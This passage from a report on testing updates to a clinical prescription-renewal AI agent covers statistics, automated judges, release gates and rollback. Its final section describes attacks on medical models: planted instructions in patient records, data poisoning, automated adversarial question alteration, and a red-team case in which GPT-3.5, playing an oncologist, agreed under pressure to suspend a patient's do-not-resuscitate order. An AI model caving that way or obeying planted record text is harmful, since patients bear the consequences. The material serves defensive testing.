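Before a non-inferiority test, the clinic sets a margin, the largest loss in performance it would accept. The test starts from the assumption that the new version is worse by at least that much, and the update passes only if the data contradict this. With a margin of 2 points, the whole confidence interval for the change in performance must lie above −2. Its lower end is −2.6, so the update fails. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) uses a 90% interval, which corresponds to one-sided tests at the 5% level. Here that interval runs from −2.4 to +0.4, so the update still fails.

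The size of the test affects the two approaches in opposite ways. In the table below, the proportions of broken and repaired cases stay the same, and only the number of cases tested changes.

| Cases | Broken / repaired | McNemar p | 95% interval, in points | Within a 2-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 / 3 | about 0.7 | about −6 to +4 | No |
| 1,000 | 40 / 30 | 0.23 | −2.6 to +0.6 | No |
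| 3,000 | 120 / 90 | 0.04 | −1.95 to −0.05 | Yes |

A vendor that only has to show "no significant difference" can improve its chances by testing fewer cases, while one that has to show non-inferiority needs to test more. In the last row, the update is significantly worse but still passes, because the data show a real loss of less than 2 points.

The error is common in medical research. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* describes a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 67% of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because an ordinary test had found no significant difference, and only 23% used a suitable test with a margin set beforehand. The licensing-exam comparison by Wang and colleagues is easy to misread in the same way. DeepSeek's one-point drop was not significant, but if the two scores are treated as independent,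 the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 2.

According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China's regulator treats retraining a medical device's model on new data as a major change if performance differs significantly from the registered version. Otherwise the manufacturer can handle the change internally. Unless other rules set the size of the test, a small test makes internal handling more likely because it is less likely to detect a difference.

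Choosing the margin is a clinical judgement. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* asks investigators to specify and justify it in advance, since anyone who has already seen a result of −2.6 could propose a margin of 3 so that the agent passes. A 2-point margin on overall accuracy would permit up to 20 more wrong decisions in every 1,000. That might be tolerable if the extra errors were unnecessary referrals to clinicians, but not if they were renewals of prescriptions the agent should have stopped.

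### Small losses that add up

Margins let small losses add up over repeated updates. If each version may be up to 2 points less accurate than the one before, five updates can lower the agent's accuracy by 10 points without breaking the rule. Drug researchers call this "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated long series of updates to diagnostic software and found that bio-creep happened regularly under simple approval rules, even when the patient population stayed the same.

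It helps to keep a fixed reference, as in *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), which compares each retrained version of a sepsis model with the first. A version goes to clinical review if it catches less than 66% of sepsis cases, or if its catch rate is more than 1.5 percentage points below the first version's. The first version caught 72.3%, so a later one that caught 70.2% went to review. Oddly, the system approved the next version, which caught only 69.7%.

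A fixed reference doesn't remove the problem entirely. A test at the 5% level can still pass one in twenty updates that fall just outside the margin, and a long series of updates gives many chances for this error. Feng and colleagues designed two rules that limit such errors over the whole series. In their simulations, the rules controlled the creep with little loss of useful updates, but their guarantees assume a stable patient population. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) considers changing patient populations and finds that some established methods for this case give error limits too wide to be useful over realistic periods.

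### Counting changed decisions

All of the comparisons so far need an answer key. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simpler statistic that doesn't:

$$D=\Pr[g_t(x)\neq g_{t+1}(x)]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ produces for request $x$. For the renewal agent, the types are renew, ask a question, and pass to a clinician. If 50 of 1,000 requests get a different type of outcome after the update, $D$ is 5%, and a clinician can review those 50.

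Abbas and colleagues point out that $D$ misses any change in content within the same outcome. If the old version renewed lisinopril at 10 mg and the new one renews it at 20 mg, both outcomes are "renew". $D$ also misses errors that the two versions share, and it doesn't measure the direction of a change. An update that turns 50 renewals into referrals has the same $D$ as one that turns 50 referrals into renewals, though the second is far more worrying. A table of which outcomes changed into which would show the difference.

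Chance inflates $D$ as well. If the agent passes a borderline request to a clinician in 90% of runs and renews it in the other 10%, two runs of the same version will disagree 18% of the time. A tester should therefore compare the old version with itself before interpreting $D$. Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model on 25,282 questions with an identical command, and 1.3% of the answers changed between right and wrong. Harmless changes of hardware or serving software raised this to as much as 2.8%.

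They also tested two compressed versions of that model, which changed 8.7% and 9.0% of answers. In the first, 1,095 answers went from right to wrong and 1,106 from wrong to right. In the second, 1,241 went from right to wrong and 1,042 from wrong to right, a net loss of 0.79 percentage points that is unlikely to be due to chance. McNemar's test detects the second version's loss but finds no significant change in the first, because the new errors and corrections cancel out in the test even though they would affect different patients in a clinic.

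### Severity

Suppose five of the 40 broken cases were unsafe renewals and the other 35 were unnecessary referrals to a clinician, while all 30 repaired cases had been unnecessary referrals. The overall test was not significant, but testing unsafe renewals alone, with five broken and none repaired, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.03.

Even when errors are weighted by severity, enough minor repairs can offset unsafe renewals in the total. If an unsafe renewal counts 20 times as much as an unnecessary referral, the breaks add 135 units of error and the repairs remove 30. Repairing another 105 unnecessary referrals would bring the net change to zero, but five patients in every 1,000 would still get an unsafe renewal.

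Abbas and colleagues avoid this trade by keeping severe harms out of the score. Each class of severe failure gets its own maximum probability, and no gain elsewhere can compensate for exceeding it. Their paper is a conceptual argument without an experiment. They leave the limits as value judgements, which they say the operator shouldn't make alone. The approach does suit rare failures. With a limit of 1 in 1,000 for unsafe renewals, the update clearly fails, because five failures in 1,000 cases give a lower 95% confidence limit of about 2 in 1,000.

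### Subgroups and many measures

Losses can also be concentrated in one group of patients. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cases involve advanced kidney disease, and the update breaks ten of these and repairs two. Accuracy in this group drops by 8 percentage points. In the other 900 cases, the update breaks 30 and repairs 28. Accuracy there drops by 0.2 points, so the overall drop of 1.0 point describes neither group well.

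A test with no failures is also less reassuring when the group is small. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the rule of three to groups defined by age or sex. If only 60 of the test cases involve patients over 80, and the agent passes all 60, the upper limit on its failure rate for that group is still about 5%.

The exact p-value for the kidney patients is 0.04. This would be convincing if the clinic had planned to examine this group, but much less so if someone noticed it after searching 20 groups. When an update has changed nothing, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0025, so the kidney result is no longer significant.

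But a result that misses the stricter threshold doesn't show that the kidney patients are safe. The correction reduces false alarms but also makes real harm harder to detect, and missing real harm may be the worse mistake. A sensible response is to collect new kidney cases and use them to test only for harm to kidney patients.

Overall tests and subgroup tests catch different faults. Kübler and colleagues combine results from several question sets in two main ways. The first pools all the cases and works best when an update makes everything slightly worse. The second takes the set with the most significant drop and adjusts for having picked it. For one compressed model, the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21. The second test gave 0.014, based on a set of difficult science questions where the model got 17 wrong that the original had answered correctly and four right that the original had missed.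 The lower p-value could still be due to chance, since they tried ten variants of the original model.

Requiring an update to pass on many measures can also block a good one. If a release depends on 20 independent non-inferiority tests, and a harmless update has a 90% chance of passing each, it has only a 12% chance of passing them all. These tests need no Bonferroni correction, because requiring every test to pass doesn't make a bad update more likely to get through. But each test needs enough cases to pass a harmless update reliably, and a clinic can collect that many for only a few measures. It should choose those measures before the test and treat a surprising result on any other measure as a reason to gather new cases.

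## Release tests before an update reaches patients

A release gate is a written rule that an update must satisfy before it reaches patients. In the renewal example, the vendor has a candidate version built on the replacement model and about 60 days to decide whether to release it. Under a thorough gate, the vendor first classifies the change, then reruns cases that earlier versions got wrong, tests new cases, and checks the agent's actions as well as its final answers. If the candidate passes, it runs unseen beside the live version and then serves a few patients, while the old version stays ready to take over. A gate can't stop a silent update, because nobody knows there is anything to test.

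### Classifying the change and setting the pass marks

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends treating every model update as a governed change, with version control, criteria set in advance, documented approval and a way to suspend the system or roll it back. The tests can still depend on what changed. If the vendor corrects a spelling mistake in a message to patients, rerunning the tests for known failures may be enough. If the clinics add a drug to the renewal protocol, the vendor also needs new test cases involving that drug. A new foundation model can alter every step, so it needs the full set of release tests. The vendor should test all the changes in a release together, because OpenAI suspected that its sycophantic model resulted from combining changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

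Chishti and colleagues propose that whoever deploys a model should write "production contracts", explicit rules for acceptable behaviour with measurable thresholds. The deployer groups test cases by risk and runs each case several times. A "compatibility gate" then compares each group's results with the threshold for that group, and any violation blocks the update until someone reviews it. Their example is a programming assistant that must pass more than 95% of tests on database code, format every structured output correctly and produce no security violations. A contract for the renewal agent might look like this.

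| Risk | Test cases | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The agent renews despite a hard stop | 300 requests with a hard stop | No renewals |
| The safeguard can't read the form | Every form written during testing | No unreadable forms |
| The agent misses drugs from other clinics | 100 records with outside prescriptions | Full list retrieved every time |
| The agent refers patients unnecessarily | 1,000 routine requests | No worse than the live version, within a 2-point margin |

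The evidence for this method is thin. Chishti and colleagues tried it by hand on 25 programming prompts and seven Claude models. Database and authentication code stayed stable across models, while tasks with structured output changed more. For example, one model wrote JavaScript where the prompt required Python, and others returned empty output. An overall pass rate could have hidden this pattern. But the test did not involve a live service, so it can't show whether a gate would have prevented any harm. Chishti and colleagues also chose their thresholds by intuition and had no way to tell whether their prompts covered the important failures.

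A gate that allows no failures will sometimes block an agent that rarely fails. In a test of 300 cases, an agent that handles 99.9% of hard-stop requests correctly has a 26% chance of being blocked, while one that handles 99% correctly has a 5% chance of passing. The clinics may accept that many false alarms when testing for unsafe renewals, but probably not when testing for clumsy sentences in messages.

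### Known failures and fresh cases

A known failure is a case that an earlier version handled wrongly, whether in testing or with a real patient. The vendor keeps each one and reruns it several times for every update. These cases take little work to reuse, but the engineers have seen them and may have written instructions specifically to pass them. An updated agent can therefore pass them all and still mishandle a similar request that is worded differently.

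*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing a candidate version directly with the one it would replace, on a sealed set of cases not used in development. The assessors shouldn't know which version produced which answer. A set stops being independent once its results guide revisions, and rotating the cases does not fully solve this.

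Choosing between prompts creates the same problem. Suppose the vendor tries 20 equally good prompts, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the highest-scoring prompt will look about 1.9 points better than it is. Testing the winner on cases that weren't used to choose it removes this bias.

Recent requests from the clinics can supply fresh test cases, once a clinician has decided the right answer for each. Rare situations may have to be invented. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, asked clinicians to guess which visits in a test set were real. The clinicians labelled 86% of the synthetic visits as synthetic, but also 37% of the real ones. They found the invented conversations too polished, with speakers never talking over each other. An agent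 could do well on such conversations and still struggle with a patient who mentions dizziness in the middle of an unrelated story.

### Checking the actions as well as the answer

An agent can reach the correct decision through a faulty process. Suppose the candidate refers the woman on lisinopril to a clinician because she feels dizzy, but never retrieves the record of the spironolactone that another clinic prescribed. A test that checks only the final decision would mark this as correct. If the next patient on the same two drugs has no symptoms, the agent would renew her prescription.

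The vendor can find this fault by recording every tool call, including its options and result. Mirto and colleagues argue that tests of agents need to define acceptable variation. Requiring the candidate to repeat the old version's steps exactly would be too strict, because two different sequences can both be safe. For the renewal agent, the rules might require a complete medication list before any decision and forbid sending an order to the pharmacy until the safeguard has checked the form. The sequence of other steps could vary.

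The vendor should also make tools fail on purpose. If the pharmacy database times out, the agent should say that it couldn't check the patient's drugs, and a clinician should take over. An agent that treats a failed search as an empty medication list is dangerous, and a test in which every tool works would never reveal that error.

Recorded tool outputs make these tests repeatable, but only if the new model makes calls that were recorded. If it searches for a laboratory result that the old model never requested, the vendor needs a simulated record system that can return one. This takes more work to build, but small error rates compound over a sequence of steps. If each of six steps succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, the whole sequence succeeds only 94% of the time.

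Few papers study how to keep such evidence up to date. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues classified, 105 were mainly about agents' behaviour and 14 were about whether a result stays valid over time. These counts don't measure the papers' quality.

### How an automated judge scores

Ordinary code can check whether a form is valid or a dose is within range. Judging whether a note captures what mattered in a visit requires interpretation. Clinicians can do this, but reading thousands of notes for every update takes them too long. Vendors therefore use automated judges, which are language models that score an agent's output against written criteria.

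Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, describe the judge used for Hyperscribe, which listens to a visit and updates the patient's chart. Each case has its own rubric, a list of criteria with weights. The judge decides how fully the note satisfies each criterion, from 0 to 1, and the score is

$$S=100\times\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $s_i$ is the judge's mark for it.

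Suppose a rubric for the woman's note gives 5 points for recording the dizziness, 5 for listing spironolactone, 3 for completeness and 2 for not repeating what the chart already contains. A note that omits spironolactone but earns every other point, including those for completeness, scores 67%. In a longer rubric, the same omission would lower the score even less. A gate should therefore treat a dangerous omission as a failure in itself, not only as lost points.

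For each case, a clinician compared three to five notes, picked the best and the worst, and then wrote the rubric's criteria. To check the rubric, the judge scored those two notes three times each. Shah and colleagues accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest. Clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, and just over half passed. Among the rubrics used in the study, the median gap between best and worst notes was 83 points. This gap partly reflects the selection process, which excluded any rubric that failed to separate the two notes.

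The judge was also consistent. When it scored the same note twice with a clinician's rubric, the median difference was zero, although about one pair in twenty differed by 8 points or more. A consistent judge can still be inaccurate, for example if it misses the same omission every time.

Judges seem particularly weak at catching omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test in which eight judge designs did little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed, though they were good at noticing added or altered facts. Telling the judges to check completeness didn't help much, but performance partly recovered when they compared every fact in the transcript with the note. This matters for a renewal agent because the missing fact may be the second drug.

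High agreement with clinicians can conceal such errors. In a hypothetical example from Abou Mrad and colleagues, a judge disagrees with clinicians on ten of 100 notes, missing five unsafe notes and raising five false alarms. If 50 of the notes are unsafe, the judge catches 90% of them. If only five are unsafe, it catches none, yet agreement is 90% in both cases. A vendor should therefore report how many unsafe outputs the judge missed, and clinicians should review a random sample of those it passed without first seeing its verdict, which may sway them.

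Clinicians also disagree with one another. In an audit of 124 urology consultations, three urologists reached only slight to fair agreement about which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. Clinicians can settle on one label when a question has a definite answer, such as whether the note kept an instruction to seek emergency care. But they may differ on whether a note is detailed enough, so a judge's rating can reasonably be expected only to fall within the range of their opinions.

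Adding more judges may not help. In a study of decision support for children, also cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues, panels of different models agreed with physicians no better than the best single judge. The judges agreed with one another more than with physicians. When asked for a pass or fail, the judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers physicians had rated unsafe.

A judge's weaknesses do more harm when the judge is used to choose between versions. A vendor that tries many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring one tends to select for whatever the judge rewards or fails to detect. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a prompt that reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points when scored by one judge and by 13.1 points when scored by a judge from another model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. Evidence that a change was safe should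 not come only from the judge that guided it.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed agent

A judge depends on a model, a prompt and a rubric, so it can change as an agent can. In an audit of three commercial documentation systems, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Abou Mrad and colleagues advise locking the judge's whole configuration before a test and treating the judge as new whenever its underlying model is updated, even if the product keeps its name.

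If the judge does change, the vendor can rescore stored outputs from the old agent. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the old and new agents, $J_1$ and $J_2$ the old and new judges, and $S_J(A)$ the average score that judge $J$ gives to agent $A$ on the same cases. The total change splits into two parts:

$$S_{J_2}(A_2)-S_{J_1}(A_1)=\underbrace{[S_{J_2}(A_2)-S_{J_2}(A_1)]}_{\text{agent}}+\underbrace{[S_{J_2}(A_1)-S_{J_1}(A_1)]}_{\text{judge}}$$

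Suppose the average score rises from 84 to 92 after an update to both the agent and the judge. The vendor then has the new judge score the old agent's stored notes, and they average 90. Six of the eight points therefore come from the change in judge, and only two come from improvement in the agent.

This calculation shows that the judge changed, but not which judge was right. For that, the vendor needs a fixed set of outputs that clinicians have already labelled. If the new judge starts passing notes that clinicians rated unsafe, it has become worse. Clinicians also need to label some of the new agent's outputs, because the new agent may make mistakes that never appeared in the old set.

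### Seven versions of Hyperscribe

Canvas Medical, for example, has repeatedly used a release test for its product Hyperscribe. The company built a set of 823 cases, of which 736 came from real visits by 168 patients and 87 were synthetic. Twenty clinicians wrote the 1,646 rubrics in the final set, two for each case. Each candidate version then produced ten notes per case, five with OpenAI models and five with Anthropic models.

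| Version | Main change | Median score | Lower quartile | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting point | 84.0% | 54.2% | 33.1 |
| 2 | Prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 50.7% | 33.9 |
| 3 | More structured parameters | 83.6% | 50.0% | 33.8 |
| 4 | Separate detection for each section of the note | 83.3% | 58.5% | 30.9 |
| 5 | Newer foundation models | 94.7% | 81.0% | 27.9 |
| 6 | Cheaper models for simpler steps | 94.8% | 81.0% | 28.3 |
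| 7 | Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% | 28.8 |

The first three rounds of changes hardly moved the median, although version 4 had a somewhat better lower quartile. The median then rose by 11 points when Canvas Medical updated the foundation models. A gate can also check whether a cost-saving change hurts performance. Version 6 sent simpler steps to smaller models, which cut the cost of running the agent by an estimated 20% to 30% with no visible drop in the median.

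Some notes were still poor after the update. A quarter of the scores in version 5 were at or below 81%, and the standard deviation of 28 points implies a group of very low scores. For example, the standard deviation would be about 28 if nine notes in ten scored 93% and the tenth scored zero. A few of the low scores may reflect unusual rubrics rather than bad notes, but the median can't show which.

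Shah and colleagues don't report how many individual notes or cases got worse between versions, so the results can't rule out regressions. They also don't give a minimum score that a version had to reach. Only 4.4% of the cases, about 36, were high-acuity, too few to detect uncommon failures in the sickest patients. The rubrics measure how faithfully a note records the visit, but not whether the clinical decisions were sound or what happened to the patient.

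The agreement results also need careful interpretation. Shah and colleagues ranked the ten notes for each case using each clinician's rubric and a third rubric written by OpenAI's o3 model. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of 0.42 means that two rankings agree on 71% of pairs. In the first four versions, the median tau was 0.47 to 0.57 between clinicians' rubrics and 0.34 to 0.44 between a clinician's rubric and the model's. In the last three versions, it was 0.38 to 0.43 between clinicians' rubrics and 0.42 to 0.46 between a clinician's rubric and the model's.

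Shah and colleagues conclude that the model's rubrics, which cost about $0.02 each compared with $29.50 for a clinician's, can supplement those of clinicians. They acknowledge that the convergence arises partly because most notes in the later versions scored near the maximum, which makes any ranking less stable. The same automated judge also applied all the rubrics, so anything the judge consistently missed would affect every ranking. Agreement between two clinicians' rubrics does not show that two clinicians who read the notes would agree.

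Writing the rubrics took 919 clinician hours over five months, including training. At the study's assumed rate of $100 an hour, this cost about $92,000, roughly as much as the computing for testing 25 versions at about $3,600 each. The rubrics can be reused for the original cases, but fresh cases need new ones. At the same pace, writing two rubrics for each of 100 fresh cases would take another 59 hours.

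Canvas Medical also collected 107 comments from clinicians using Hyperscribe between September and December 2025. The share reporting errors fell from 78.6% to 30.0%, and the share with positive observations rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. One early complaint was that the agent had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The team rewrote a prompt and changed the speech-recognition supplier, and such complaints became rare.

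The comments are weak evidence that the updates caused the improvement, because there was no control group. Clinicians may have learned to use the agent better, or the unhappy ones may have stopped commenting. The number of comments may also be small, since the percentages fit as few as 14 in September and 20 in December. Still, live comments can reveal problems that a set of test cases won't. For example, the paper describes "cross-patient data contamination" with an unclear cause as a complex problem to investigate. A test that runs each case in isolation is unlikely to expose it.

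Retries are also worth measuring before release. In the experiments, 6.6% of attempts to generate a note had at least one error, often an unexpected format. Automatic retries raised the completion rate to 99.6%. If an update doubled the number of errors, retries could hide most of the effect, and clinicians might notice only that the agent had become slower.

Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded both studies. Its employees and contractors led them, and five of the clinician evaluators are co-authors. Hyperscribe's source code is public, and Shah and colleagues say they are sharing the cases, which would let outsiders repeat the tests and check results that so far come only from the company.

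### AEGIS and the decision to release

AEGIS sets out in advance the decisions that test results can lead to. Afdideh and colleagues, mainly at the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm, designed it for models that developers retrain as new patient data arrive, and published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026. Its rules apply in the order below, and the thresholds come from a test on predicting sepsis.

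| Decision | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | The candidate finds fewer than 65% of sepsis cases | No release |
| Clinical review | It finds fewer than 66%, correctly clears fewer than 60% of other patients, or has fallen too far below the first approved version | People must validate it |
| Conditional approval | A moderate share of the input features has shifted, or there is a concern about fairness or explainability | Release with extra monitoring |
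| Approve | None of the above applies | Release |

A separate alarm goes off if the version already in use performs too poorly on new patients, or if more than 90% of the input features have shifted. The alarm is independent of the approval decision, so a candidate can receive approval while the alarm is on. The worst combination is a rejection with an alarm, because the current version may be failing and there is no safe new version to replace it.

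The sepsis test used 20,336 patients from one hospital, with 4,067 of them set aside as a permanent test set. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Over 11 rounds, AEGIS approved eight candidates, sent one to clinical review, approved one conditionally and rejected one. The rejected model was trained on deliberately corrupted data and found only 42.8% of sepsis cases. Its AUC was still 0.912, compared with 0.922 for the first model, so a gate based only on AUC could have approved it.

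The researchers designed the last five rounds to test the different decisions, so the results mainly confirm that the rules work as written. Oddly, a moderate shift in the data led to conditional approval, while an extreme shift two rounds later led to full approval with an alarm. Afdideh and colleagues specify in their preprint that conditional approval covers shifts in 30% to 70% of features and that the alarm starts above 90%. A shift in 80% of features would trigger neither by itself.

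The extreme round was also the one in which AEGIS approved a model that had fallen too far below the first version. The researchers' comparison with simpler sets of rules helps explain why. Without the alarm, the rules would have sent that model to clinical review. The alarm was meant to improve safety, but it came with an exception that deferred the check against the first version, which made the release decision more lenient.

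A test with real differences between two hospitals is more informative. In batches of 100 patients, the drift score separated the hospitals perfectly, but it never reached the 30% threshold. It crossed the threshold in 11% of batches of 200 patients and in every batch of 500. The 100 batches from the original hospital produced no false alarms.

The second model outlined brain tumours on scans from 2,601 people. Here AEGIS could only approve or reject candidates, and it used the Dice score, which measures how closely the model's outline overlaps an expert's. It rejected the first two candidates, approved the next five (two of them with an alarm), and then rejected five in a row. Those five scored between 0.698 and 0.723 on the permanent test set, above the safety floor of 0.676 but below the 0.742 of the last approved version. AEGIS would have approved all five if its rules had allowed a drop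 slightly larger than 0.019.

Some of those five may have been better for current patients. One scored 0.931 on the newest batch of scans, while the last approved version had scored 0.892 on an earlier batch. The newer scans may have been easier, and AEGIS didn't run both versions on the same batch to find out. A permanent test set makes versions comparable, but it can favour a model that suits past patients better than current ones.

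Neither model was a language model, and neither study involved live deployment. The drift score compares columns of numbers, so it wouldn't work directly on patients' messages or an agent's choice of tools. Judging an agent's candidate version separately from its live version would still be useful.

### Running the candidate unseen, then on a few patients

A candidate that passes these tests can run unseen alongside the old version. It receives a copy of each live request and makes its own decision, but only the old version's decision takes effect. The vendor has to block any candidate action that would change something, such as sending an order to the pharmacy or a message to a patient. Afdideh and colleagues suggest a related setup, in which earlier approved versions keep running in the background to help detect corrupted training data, but they haven't tested it.

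Running the old and new versions in parallel for a week gives the renewal clinics 1,000 pairs of decisions on current patients. Clinicians can review the cases where the decisions differ and a random sample of the rest.

Parallel running is limited for agents that hold conversations, because the patient sees only the old version's messages. If the candidate asks a patient about dizziness and the old version asks about side effects, she sees only the question about side effects, and nobody knows how she would have answered the one about dizziness. From that point on, the vendor can stop the comparison or continue it with a simulated patient, but it can no longer test the candidate on the real conversation.

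Releasing the candidate to a few users fills this gap but exposes them to its mistakes. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest that a blinded comparison on stored cases, followed by a monitored release, may be enough for a narrow, low-risk change. For broad, high-risk changes that are hard to reverse, they recommend a prospective study in the setting where clinicians will use the system.

A small release is poor at finding rare errors. If the candidate wrongly renews one prescription in every 200 requests, it takes 598 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. At 5% of requests, or 50 a week, that takes 12 weeks, longer than the supplier's 60 days' notice. Parallel running on every request would take about four days, provided clinicians recognise the error. The small release is better for checking whether patients understand the agent's questions and whether its referrals reach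 the right clinician.

Randomly choosing which clinics or patients get the candidate version would make the comparison fairer. If it goes only to the clinic with the most enthusiastic staff, or only to patients with one simple prescription, good results may not carry over to other clinics or patients. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, describes platform trials that can add new model versions as extra groups and drop old ones under a single protocol, so each update doesn't need a new trial.

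### Keeping a rollback ready

Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend setting rollback criteria before release. If clinical performance falls short, the vendor should reverse the update even if the judge's scores improved. For the renewal agent, one renewal despite a hard stop might be enough to suspend the new version, while a rise in unnecessary referrals might lead to a review first.

To roll back a faulty update, the vendor needs the old model and the prompt, documents, tool settings and safeguards that worked with it. The vendor should practise the switch before release. After a real rollback, clinicians have to recheck the decisions that the faulty version made, since restoring the old agent doesn't cancel a prescription that a patient has already collected.

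The clinics also need a plan for what AEGIS classes as rejection with an alarm, and for a candidate that fails when the old model is about to be retired. The remaining option is to switch the agent off and return its work to people. If a clinician needs three minutes for each request, 1,000 requests a week take 50 hours. A clinic that has already assigned those hours to other work will be under pressure to accept a doubtful update.

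### The cost of a gate and the cost of waiting

A vendor with many customers can afford to test every update. At Hyperscribe's rate, testing 12 versions a year would cost about $43,000 in computing. A small clinic could hardly repeat all of that work, so the vendor has to run the main tests and share the results. The clinic can focus its tests on its own templates, protocol and patients, which the vendor's cases may not represent.

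Delaying an update can also harm patients. Clinicians couldn't benefit from Hyperscribe's better notes until the updated version went live. Suppose nine in ten updates to the renewal agent each prevent one unsafe renewal a week, while the tenth causes 20 extra a week and would run for eight weeks before anyone noticed. Testing every update for two weeks before release would prevent 160 unsafe renewals if it caught the bad update, but delaying the nine good ones would lead to 18. If the bad update caused only two extra unsafe renewals a week, catching it would prevent 16, fewer than the 18 caused by the delays.

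Requiring every test before release is most justified when an update could do serious harm that would go unnoticed for weeks, such as a new foundation model for an agent that renews prescriptions. A change to the layout of a draft note usually doesn't carry that risk. If the live version is causing harm, waiting for every test would be hard to defend. The vendor can suspend the affected function, release a narrow repair after rerunning the known failures and hard-stop cases, and complete the other tests while clinicians check the agent's decisions.

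## Adversarial testing after an update

Most release tests use ordinary requests to estimate how often the updated agent goes wrong. An adversarial test instead searches for requests that make it go wrong. The tester picks or alters cases, then tries harder ones if the agent handles those correctly. A single confirmed failure proves that the failure is possible, but not that it's common, because the tester was looking for it.

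Adversarial testing is an efficient way to find faults that ordinary cases seldom reveal. If one patient in 2,000 describes a dose in a way that the new model handles incorrectly, a random sample of 300 requests has only a 14% chance of including such a patient. A tester who suspects the problem can write 20 such requests in an afternoon. However, a clean result applies only to the kinds of faults that the testers thought of.

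### Hostile users, corrupted records and ordinary patients

Testers should report results separately for different sources of trouble, because they differ in frequency and need different repairs.

| Source of trouble | Example for the renewal agent | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile user | Someone invents a lost supply to get extra tablets | Keep to the protocol, whatever the story |
| Corrupted document or record | A clerk types a potassium of 41 instead of 4.1, or somebody plants a false instruction in a note | Question impossible values, and never take orders from a record |
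| Vague, insistent or mistaken patient | A man forgets the name of his new drug but wants his refill today | Keep asking, or pass the case to a clinician |

An insistent person can cause a failure without any technical skill. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which someone played the relative of an 89-year-old man with lung cancer who had declined resuscitation. GPT-3.5, playing the oncologist, first promised to review the decision. When the relative pressed harder and threatened to sue, it agreed to suspend the man's do-not-resuscitate order for the night.

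Corrupted records matter more for agents than for chatbots because an agent acts on the records it reads. In *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), researchers attacked a healthcare workflow before and after a redesign, using five models and 500 attacks in total. The attacks came through tampered requests, retrieved documents and free-text fields in the patient's record. The researchers wrote their own attacks because general security tests may miss clinically dangerous outputs that break no security policy.

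The redesign completely blocked the route for tampered requests, so each model faced 60 attacks before the change and 40 after. A clinic comparing two versions this way should report the results separately for the attacks that both versions faced. Suppose 30 of 60 attacks worked on the old version, 15 of them by the route that the update removed, and 10 of 40 worked on the new one. The overall success rate halves from 50% to 25%, but on the 40 shared attacks it falls only from 37.5% to 25%. The researchers ran each attack only once per model and workflow, so chance could account for some of the individual differences.

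*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) provides a test environment in which medical agents answer diagnostic questions, plan treatment, and handle billing and insurance. It includes both normal tasks and attacks meant to cause unsafe diagnoses, harmful treatment, fraudulent bills or privacy breaches. The normal tasks help testers tell whether an agent is resisting the attacks or just can't do the work.

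An attacker could also corrupt the foundation model before the clinic receives it. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026) reviews 41 security studies and concludes that 100 to 500 altered training examples can compromise a model, however large the training set. The resulting errors look like natural mistakes, so standard validation may not expose them. Abtahi suggests comparing the current version with the previous two and having clinicians review the cases where the versions disagree, which is possible only while the older versions still run. Nobody has validated this proposal, and the paper's healthcare scenarios are hypothetical.

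### What DAS found in 2025

DAS, short for "dynamic, automatic and systematic", uses language models to attack other language models. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) used it to test 15 models for robustness, privacy, bias and hallucination, and a sixteenth for robustness only. The models included GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma, a medical model from Google. All 16 date from mid-2025 or earlier, and they were tested on text responses, not as agents with tools.

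The first robustness test used 100 exam questions that each model had already answered correctly. A testing agent could alter a question in six ways, such as adding irrelevant details, inserting a misleading opinion, replacing a measurement with an impossible one, or reversing the question so that the model had to pick out every wrong option. If the model still answered correctly, the agent chose another alteration, for up to five rounds. Every alteration started from the original question so that the case would not drift too far from it.

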